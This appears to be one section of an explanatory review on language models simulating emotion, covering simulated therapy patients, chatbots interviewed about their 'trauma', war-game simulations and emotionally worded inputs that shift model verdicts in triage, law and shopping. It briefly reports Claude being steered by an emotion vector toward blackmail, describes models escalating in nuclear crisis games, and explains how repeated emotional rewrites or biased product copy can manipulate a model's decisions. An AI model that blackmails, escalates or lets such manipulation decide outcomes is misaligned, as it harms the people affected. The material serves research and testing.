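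Inducing an emotion is also different from modelling a disorder. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* compared people who had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with people who did not. Both groups reported more anxiety after a traumatic story than after a positive one, but the difference was larger in the group with PTSD. A model of PTSD would have to reproduce that contrast between the groups. GPT-4's high scores after a trauma story could equally represent a healthy person's normal reaction.

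These experiments can still serve as pilot studies for a therapist writing new material. A model's responses may show that a passage meant to be neutral reads as threatening. They may also suggest a hypothesis, for example that an exercise suited to one kind of distress will do little for another, as happened with the military account. Trying 50 versions of an exercise on a model costs almost nothing, and the researcher can then test the most interesting few on people.

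Wekenborg imagines going further, with a system in which developers of a new therapy would first have to show that it works on language models. Such a rule could do harm. It would favour therapies that sound convincing on paper and might block one that works through weeks of practice, changes in sleep or trust in a particular therapist. (Wekenborg says this is a long way off, and TU Dresden's release describes the models as an addition to human studies, not a replacement.)

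Evidence that a therapy works has to come from patients. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a trial by Heinz and colleagues of a therapy chatbot for adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders. Symptoms fell more among the chatbot's users than among people on a waiting list. Although a waiting list is a fairly weak comparison, because it can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of getting any attention, the trial did measure whether people got better.

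### Practice patients

Language models also play patients so that trainee therapists can practise on them. *MyMentorLLM* (2026) describes one such system and explains why it is needed. Trainees learn most of their core skills while treating real patients, who should not bear the risk of a beginner's mistakes. Actors can play patients, but not at the scale or with the variety that training requires, and expert supervisors are scarce.

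Simulated patients can help train counsellors even if they don't perfectly replicate real ones. *The Average Patient* (2026) cites a randomized study of more than ninety novice counsellors in which simulated practice improved their measured skill. It also cites PATIENT-Ψ, a system that changed what trainees noticed. PATIENT-Ψ builds each simulated client from a description of the client's beliefs and habits of thought. Neither result establishes that the trainees' later patients did better.

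Emotion is often the least developed part of these systems. *EmoPatient* (2026), which concerns conversations with seriously ill patients, finds that most simulators aim for realism and consistency without treating changes in the patient's emotions as a main goal. This gap is serious in such conversations because a doctor telling someone that treatment has failed needs to practise responding as shock turns into anger or silence, and a simulated patient who stays politely sad throughout offers little practice.

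In many evaluations, experts judge how realistic the simulated patient seems. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) used this method for 30 psychiatric cases. A model played the patient in each case twice, once from a structured profile generated from the case and once from the raw case notes with an instruction to play the role. Psychology experts rated each interview on eight scales and flagged errors, such as a patient who disclosed too much.

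| | Structured profile | Case notes and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with at least one error | 4 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Expert's first diagnosis matched the intended one | 29 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The structured profiles also scored higher on all eight scales. This is good evidence that they are better than a plain instruction to act the part, but both sets of patients were simulated, and according to the paper, the results do not establish equivalence to real patients. Experts diagnosed 29 out of 30 correctly, which may even mean that the simulated patients are too much like textbook cases. Real patients can be vague, have several problems at once or hide the most important one.

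### The same total, a different patient

*The Average Patient*, from November 2026, makes a stricter comparison, using real people's answers. One of its questionnaires is the PHQ-9, which asks about nine symptoms of depression and scores each from 0 to 3. Suppose two people score 9. One has every symptom mildly, scoring 1 on each, while the other scores 3 for poor sleep, tiredness and loss of appetite and 0 for everything else. They may need quite different help. If a model gave every simulated patient an even spread of symptoms like the first person's, its totals could match those of real patients perfectly, but none of its patients would resemble the second person.

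*The Average Patient* compared simulated patients, item by item, with real respondents who had the same total score, and measured how much the answers varied among people with that total. The researchers repeated the test with eight other sets of reference data, one of them from an eating-disorder questionnaire. They found that simulated patients differed from real ones in a way that their total scores did not show, and traced the difference to how the models distributed their answers to individual questions.

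It also compared the models with healthy people pretending to be ill. Psychologists already use volunteers like this to test whether a questionnaire can detect faking. The comparison suits language models well because a model told to be a depressed patient, much like a healthy volunteer given the same instruction, has to rely on what it has learned about how depression looks.

Developers also use simulated patients to test mental-health chatbots, and Wekenborg would like to use them to test apps that doctors prescribe. How realistic the simulated patients need to be depends on the test's outcome. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in reply to a message that a real person could plausibly send, the developer has found a fault, even if the rest of the simulated patient was unrealistic. If the chatbot passes, how much the result shows depends on the range of patients in the test. Models tend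 to produce too few unusual answers, and unusual patients are often the ones at greatest risk. A chatbot and a simulated patient built on the same model might also share blind spots.

### Chatbots that described their own trauma

In the studies above, researchers supplied the distress or the patient's history. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed chatbots as therapy clients and asked them about their own past. They used questions from a list for therapists and reassured the chatbots that they would be "safe, supported and heard". The questions did not suggest that training had been painful.

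Grok and Gemini answered with stories of injury, as did ChatGPT, though more cautiously. Gemini compared reinforcement learning from human feedback to having strict parents. It described red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving, as "gaslighting on an industrial scale". Claude declined to play the client, said it had no feelings and redirected the concern to the user.

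Khadangi and colleagues argue that these stories are more than role-play, and they test this in 525 sessions in the latest version of their paper, from July 2026. They counted eleven themes in the answers, including shame, fear of replacement, training and constraints. If a chatbot builds up a distressed character over a conversation, starting a new chat for every question should weaken the themes, but this made little difference overall. The first answer contained 2.33 themes on average with or without separate chats, although later answers contained more themes when the chatbot could see the earlier ones. Telling the chatbots partway through that their account was wrong did not detectably reduce the themes either, but the correction mentioned training and punishment, which may have led the chatbots to continue discussing them.

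The researchers conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", meaning that they repeatedly describe themselves in terms of training, evaluation and constraint. The researchers call this a pattern of behaviour and state that they make no claim about consciousness or suffering.

Outside experts disagree about what the stories mean. HMP Global summarizes the sceptical view that the models are repeating patterns from training text full of trauma narratives and psychological language. The psychiatrist John Torous, quoted in The Week's *Can AI feel distress?* (2026), puts less weight on where the stories come from and says the study shows that chatbots have biases that can shift with use and over time.

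The best evidence in the dispute comes from an experiment that tested four interviewer styles in 25 sessions each. One interviewer was warm, one was neutral, one restated the chatbot's answers as a cognitive therapist might, and one declined to engage emotionally. Every session ended with the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety in people.

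| Interviewer | Average GAD-7 score | Sessions scoring 10 or more | Emotional themes per answer | Technical themes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 13.1 | 80% | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% | 2.39 | 2.07 |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Emotionally distant | 0.00 | 0% | 0.27 | 2.74 |

The technical themes persisted whatever the interviewer's style, but the shame and anxiety nearly disappeared when the interviewer stopped sounding like a therapist. The persistence of the technical themes is not surprising, because a chatbot asked about its early life has little to discuss except its training, and it really has been trained, evaluated and constrained. The results are therefore good evidence of a stable habit of talking about training, but not of stable distress. Khadangi and colleagues' total count of themes obscures this difference because it combines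 technical and emotional themes.

Shame still appeared in 44% of answers when the researchers banned technical words such as "fine-tuning" from a therapy session, so it does not depend on that vocabulary. In another experiment, a warmer interviewer drew far fewer themes from Gemini. Recognizing the questionnaire doesn't explain the differences in anxiety scores, because the chatbots correctly named it in all 100 sessions. In an earlier test, showing the questions all together instead of one at a time changed the score from 12 to 0 for one version of ChatGPT and from 15 to 19 for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

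Khadangi and colleagues worry that a support chatbot that describes itself as ashamed and afraid could encourage vulnerable users to see it as a fellow sufferer, or reinforce their belief that they are worthless. Their study had no human participants, so it cannot show how often this happens. They recommend that developers test such chatbots in long, warm conversations, because neutral tests would reveal almost none of this behaviour. Claude's refusals suggest that developers can prevent the behaviour.

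The same scores are a problem for anyone who hopes to test therapies on a model. A person's anxiety may vary somewhat with the interviewer, but it would not normally go from moderate to nonexistent. The chatbots that received something like cognitive therapy also reported far more anxiety than those that had a neutral interview, which, taken at face value, would mean that a standard treatment for anxiety causes it.

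## Emotion as a source of error in high-stakes decisions

The chatbots' anxiety scores depended on the interviewer's tone, which matters little as long as nobody acts on the scores. The stakes are higher when a model helps decide who sees a doctor or how a government responds to a threat. Emotion can then cause harm in three ways. An organization may act on simulated reactions that real people do not share. A model may reach a different decision because the text it receives is emotional. Or someone may write emotionally on purpose to get the decision they want.

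### Acting on reactions that nobody had

The news site Axios reported in a story on maternal health policy that a majority of people trusted their doctors and nurses. According to The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026), the finding came from a computer simulation by the start-up Aaru, which Axios explained only later in an editor's note. The finding may have been right, but until then readers could not have known that Aaru had not surveyed real people.

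Simulated anger could mislead a company in the same way. In the punishment game, models punished unfair players about twice as often as people did. A retailer that tested a price rise on those models might cancel it to avoid anger that few customers would have felt.

The most detailed comparison with experts comes from a war game, a method governments use to rehearse crises. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts (214 people) with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the game, a US carrier group faces a large number of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players recommend a response and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, which then misfires and causes Chinese casualties. For each set-up, a model simulated 80 games, writing out the discussion among six players and then their decision.

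Players could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched the experts less well. These counts may overstate the match, because "about as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and 48 teams are too few to reveal small differences.

The simulated players also had almost no temperament. They made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to any model's choices. A planner can therefore learn little from such players about how a frightened or humiliated government would behave.

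More recent models have not clearly solved the problem. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, four crisis exercises that groups of US graduate students had already played. Each group represented a country or organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from three to six options. The models matched the students' choices 25% (Grok) to 54% (Gemini) of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second, roughly the rate expected from random choice.

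Solopova and colleagues take the drop as evidence that models update their strategies differently from people. But the students discussed the first round's results before making their next choices, whereas under the published prompt, the model gives its choices for both rounds in a single reply. The models may just have lacked information that the students had.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing badly. Deadlines changed the outcomes. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of those with a time limit. Human leaders also behave differently under pressure, but the study had no human players, so it cannot show whether deadlines would affect people in the same way. Payne considers such simulations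 useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

None of these crisis studies induced or measured emotion. They are evidence that models are generally unreliable substitutes for officials, and a government that also simulated fear or anger would add another source of error.

### A verdict that shifts with the tone

Researchers have made Claude much more likely to blackmail someone by steering it with an emotion vector, but ordinary users can only change the prompt. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* tested the mildest such change by adding one short sentence in the user's voice, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", before each question. The questions covered school mathematics, difficult reasoning problems, medical exams, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations.

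The effects were small. The table shows, in percentage points, the largest change in accuracy that any of six emotions produced on the mathematics questions. The last column is for questions that the researchers paraphrased.

| Model | Accuracy without emotion | Largest change from an added sentence | Largest drop from paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.97% | +0.45 | −6.61 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67% | −1.80 | −7.71 |
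| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.00% | −0.38 | −7.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.93% | +0.22 | −7.27 |

Changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference on the medical questions, and sentences written by graduate students had about the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. Results varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

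The paper attributes the larger drops to paraphrasing rather than emotion. This is plausible, but the results table has no neutral paraphrase for comparison. In all four models, the largest drop came with surprise, so either the emotion mattered or the surprise paraphrases were worse.

Accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. If an angry sentence turns five right answers into wrong ones and five wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same but ten people get a different answer. The paper's second experiment relies on such differences. Its method, EmotionRL, chooses an emotion for each question:

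1. The researchers ask a model every training question six times, once with each emotion, and record which answers are right.
2. They train a small network to predict from the question's meaning which emotions will lead to a right answer. If two of the six succeed, the training target gives each of those a weight of about 29% and each of the others about 11%.
3. For a new question, the network picks an emotion, and the model answers once with that emotional sentence added.

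On five sets of questions, this worked as well as or better than the average fixed emotion. The gains were modest and do not show that emotion has any special value, because the paper did not test whether choosing among six neutral sentences would work too.

Larger effects appear when the whole account is emotional and the decision requires judgement. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on medical triage. The models and physicians decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The study used GPT-4o to make some of the patients' descriptions more emotional or colloquial, with the aim of preserving the medical facts.

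GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time on the original descriptions, slightly more than an individual physician did (90.5%). Its agreement fell by 10.1 percentage points on the more colourful descriptions, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9. MedGemma, a medical model, lost at most 3.6 points under any kind of rewriting, but it started with the lowest accuracy. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewriting often made this worse.

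A rewrite might have changed the medical facts by accident, so Gourabathina and colleagues looked only at cases where the physicians' majority verdict was the same for both versions. The models still lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points on average, although this average also includes changes to the patient's stated gender. The physicians' score barely changed, but this is weak evidence that they are less sensitive than the models, because the researchers had selected cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same.

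None of the five is among today's leading models, and a better study would test emotional and colloquial wording separately. Still, a patient who describes chest pain in a panic should get the same advice as one who describes the same pain calmly, unless the panic is itself a symptom.

### Writing to win

If wording can change a model's verdict, sellers and others who stand to gain have a reason to choose their words accordingly. *Bias Beware* reworded product descriptions to exploit known human biases and measured how often language models recommended the products. Models consistently recommended a product more when its description claimed that other people liked it. They recommended it less when the description suggested that it was scarce or exclusive. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that shopping agents' choices shifted substantially with prices, ratings and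 psychological nudges. These experiments tested sales techniques more than emotional appeals, but they show that a seller can influence a model without changing the product.

Appeals to sympathy have had less success with models in court cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In one version, the defendant deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In the other, he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's attitude had no bearing on the legal question, but it appeared in the agreed facts and in the lawyers' briefs, where a real lawyer might put it. The researchers also varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction.

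The judges were an estimated 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant than that of the sympathetic one. GPT-4o was 6 points less likely to do so, but this difference was not statistically significant. It usually followed the earlier ruling. The estimate for the judges is very uncertain (between 8 and 61 points), and the defendants also had different nationalities, which may have influenced the judges.

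A second experiment suggests that sympathy does not always sway judges. In Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the question was which state's law applied to an ordinary car accident. Sympathy for either party had no significant effect on 61 federal judges or on GPT-5. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time and the judges did so 52% of the time, though in some versions the law left the judges room for discretion.

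GPT-4o was unaffected by a sympathetic defendant but changed its triage advice when a patient's description became more colourful. This may be because the legal materials specified which facts were relevant, whereas in triage the patient's own words are the evidence. If so, emotional appeals are most likely to work where the rules are vague, as in requests for a refund or discretionary aid.

An applicant could benefit from even a small effect by trying repeatedly. Suppose an emotional rewrite has a 5% chance of turning a refusal into an approval. If the attempts are independent, an applicant who submits six different rewrites has a 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26% chance of at least one approval. EmotionRL could also choose the rewrites for the applicant if the developer rewarded it for approvals instead of correct answers.

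### A good stand-in can be a poor adviser

A model should be swayed by emotion as people are when it stands in for them, but it should usually resist emotion when it advises them. If sympathy shifts judges' decisions by 35 points, a simulated judge's decisions should shift by about 35 points too, but a model that helps a court apply the law should not shift at all. A developer therefore cannot train one model to meet both targets.

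Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o more like the judges by telling it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o mentioned the defendant's later good works but dismissed them, and its verdicts still showed no significant sympathy effect. It also stopped following the earlier ruling, which moved its average verdicts slightly closer to the judges' but made it a less reliable legal adviser.

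Asking for a forecast did not work either. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, its estimate was 17 or 18 in every version of the case.

A more flexible model might simulate a sympathetic judge when asked and apply the law strictly at other times. But it would choose between these roles based only on the prompt, which often contains text from people who want a particular verdict. Because the model can simulate sympathy, a letter in the prompt could lead it to react like a sympathetic person when it should apply the law strictly. Reasoning before answering may not prevent this, since Tak and colleagues found that it made models more sensitive to induced emotion.

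Removing all emotion from a verdict can also be a mistake. Legal realists, who hold that judges do and sometimes should look beyond the formal rules, might see the judges' sympathy as part of doing justice. Posner and Saran do not treat a model's strict rule-following as proof that it is the better judge.

### Trading for people who hate losing

A financial agent can fail its customers by ignoring emotion. Marks and Vollberg point out that the trading platform Robinhood now lets customers authorize AI agents to trade for them. They warn that agents which only maximize expected returns, as most models in their experiments tended to do, will make bets their users find unacceptable.

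Suppose a trade is equally likely to gain £700 or lose £500. An agent with no loss aversion accepts it because it gains £100 on average. A customer who gives losses twice the weight of gains (λ = 2) would rather not make it and might close the account after a loss.

Copying the customer's loss aversion on every trade can also be a mistake. A hundred independent trades like this one would gain £10,000 on average, with about a 5% chance of losing money overall. Real investments often fall together, so the true risk would be higher. Still, an agent that refused each trade would turn down a set of trades that even this customer would probably want. The agent therefore needs to know whether the customer cares about each loss or about the balance at the end of the year.

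A good financial agent should treat a customer's feelings about losses as information about what the customer wants. It should not become more cautious just because a message contains the word "terrified", unless the message reveals something new about the customer's situation or wishes.

### Testing for changed verdicts

An organization can test an advising system before using it:

1. Collect several hundred past cases and write each one in a plain style, in an emotional style and in a second plain style. The second plain version shows how much any rewording changes the verdict.
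2. Have experts confirm that the relevant facts are the same. Each expert should see only one version before giving a verdict, as in the triage study.
3. Run every version several times, starting fresh each time.
4. Count how often the verdict changes between versions, and how often it changes between runs of the same version.
5. Decide in advance how much change is acceptable, and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

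Repeated runs are essential because a model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models each question five times. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Setting the temperature to 0 may not help. *Silicon Formalism* cites a study of legal disputes in which some models, at that setting, gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions.

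Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly increased nuclear threats or use in three models, by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points. But a threat to survival is relevant to the decision as well as frightening, so this test doesn't separate the effect of emotional wording from the effect of the added facts. The second step above is meant to prevent this problem.

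To separate the effect of emotion from random variation, suppose a system approves a claim in 20% of runs with plain wording and 60% with emotional wording. One run of each will disagree 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 56% of the time. But two plain runs disagree 32% of the time and two emotional runs 48%, an average of 40%. The wording therefore accounts for 16 percentage points of the disagreement. In general, if the approval rates are p and q,

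extra disagreement = (p − q)².

The tester should calculate this for each case and average the results, so that approvals gained in some cases do not cancel approvals lost in others. Repeating the calculation with the two plain versions shows how much extra disagreement comes from rewording alone. The direction also matters, because a system that favours emotional applicants needs a different correction from one that penalizes them.

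If no verdicts change in a test of 300 cases, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 1%, which would affect 1,000 people a year in a system that handles 100,000 cases annually.

Another safeguard is to have one model reduce each letter to a list of facts and a second model decide from the list. This keeps the emotional wording away from the decision, but the first model may leave out something important. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that summaries written by a model shifted clinicians' treatment decisions but not those of other models. An organization that adds this step should test whether its summaries change decisions.

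Simulation and advice should run on separate systems, with separate instructions and records. Otherwise, a simulated customer's panic could end up in the text the adviser reads before dealing with a real customer.

### Labelling simulated answers

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) now defines participants as human beings, and its *Code of Ethics* (2026) excludes AI-generated responses from that definition. In a March 2026 draft of the code, AAPOR also said that researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data. Under the changes described in AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026), researchers must identify AI-generated responses, explain how they created them and report how many human responses an estimate is based on.

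The 2025 market research code from the International Chamber of Commerce and the industry body Esomar requires researchers to tell the public when published work used AI or synthetic data, according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*.

Under rules like these, Axios's readers would have learned at once that the patients were simulated, but the label would not have made the answers accurate. According to Ricottone's reading notes (2026), the AAPOR task force report *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) puts replacing a survey with synthetic responses at the highest level of risk, partly because the responses tend to be too uniform, especially on emotionally charged topics. Anyone who publishes simulated reactions to such a topic should therefore also publish how they compared with real people's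 reactions, or state that nobody has compared them.
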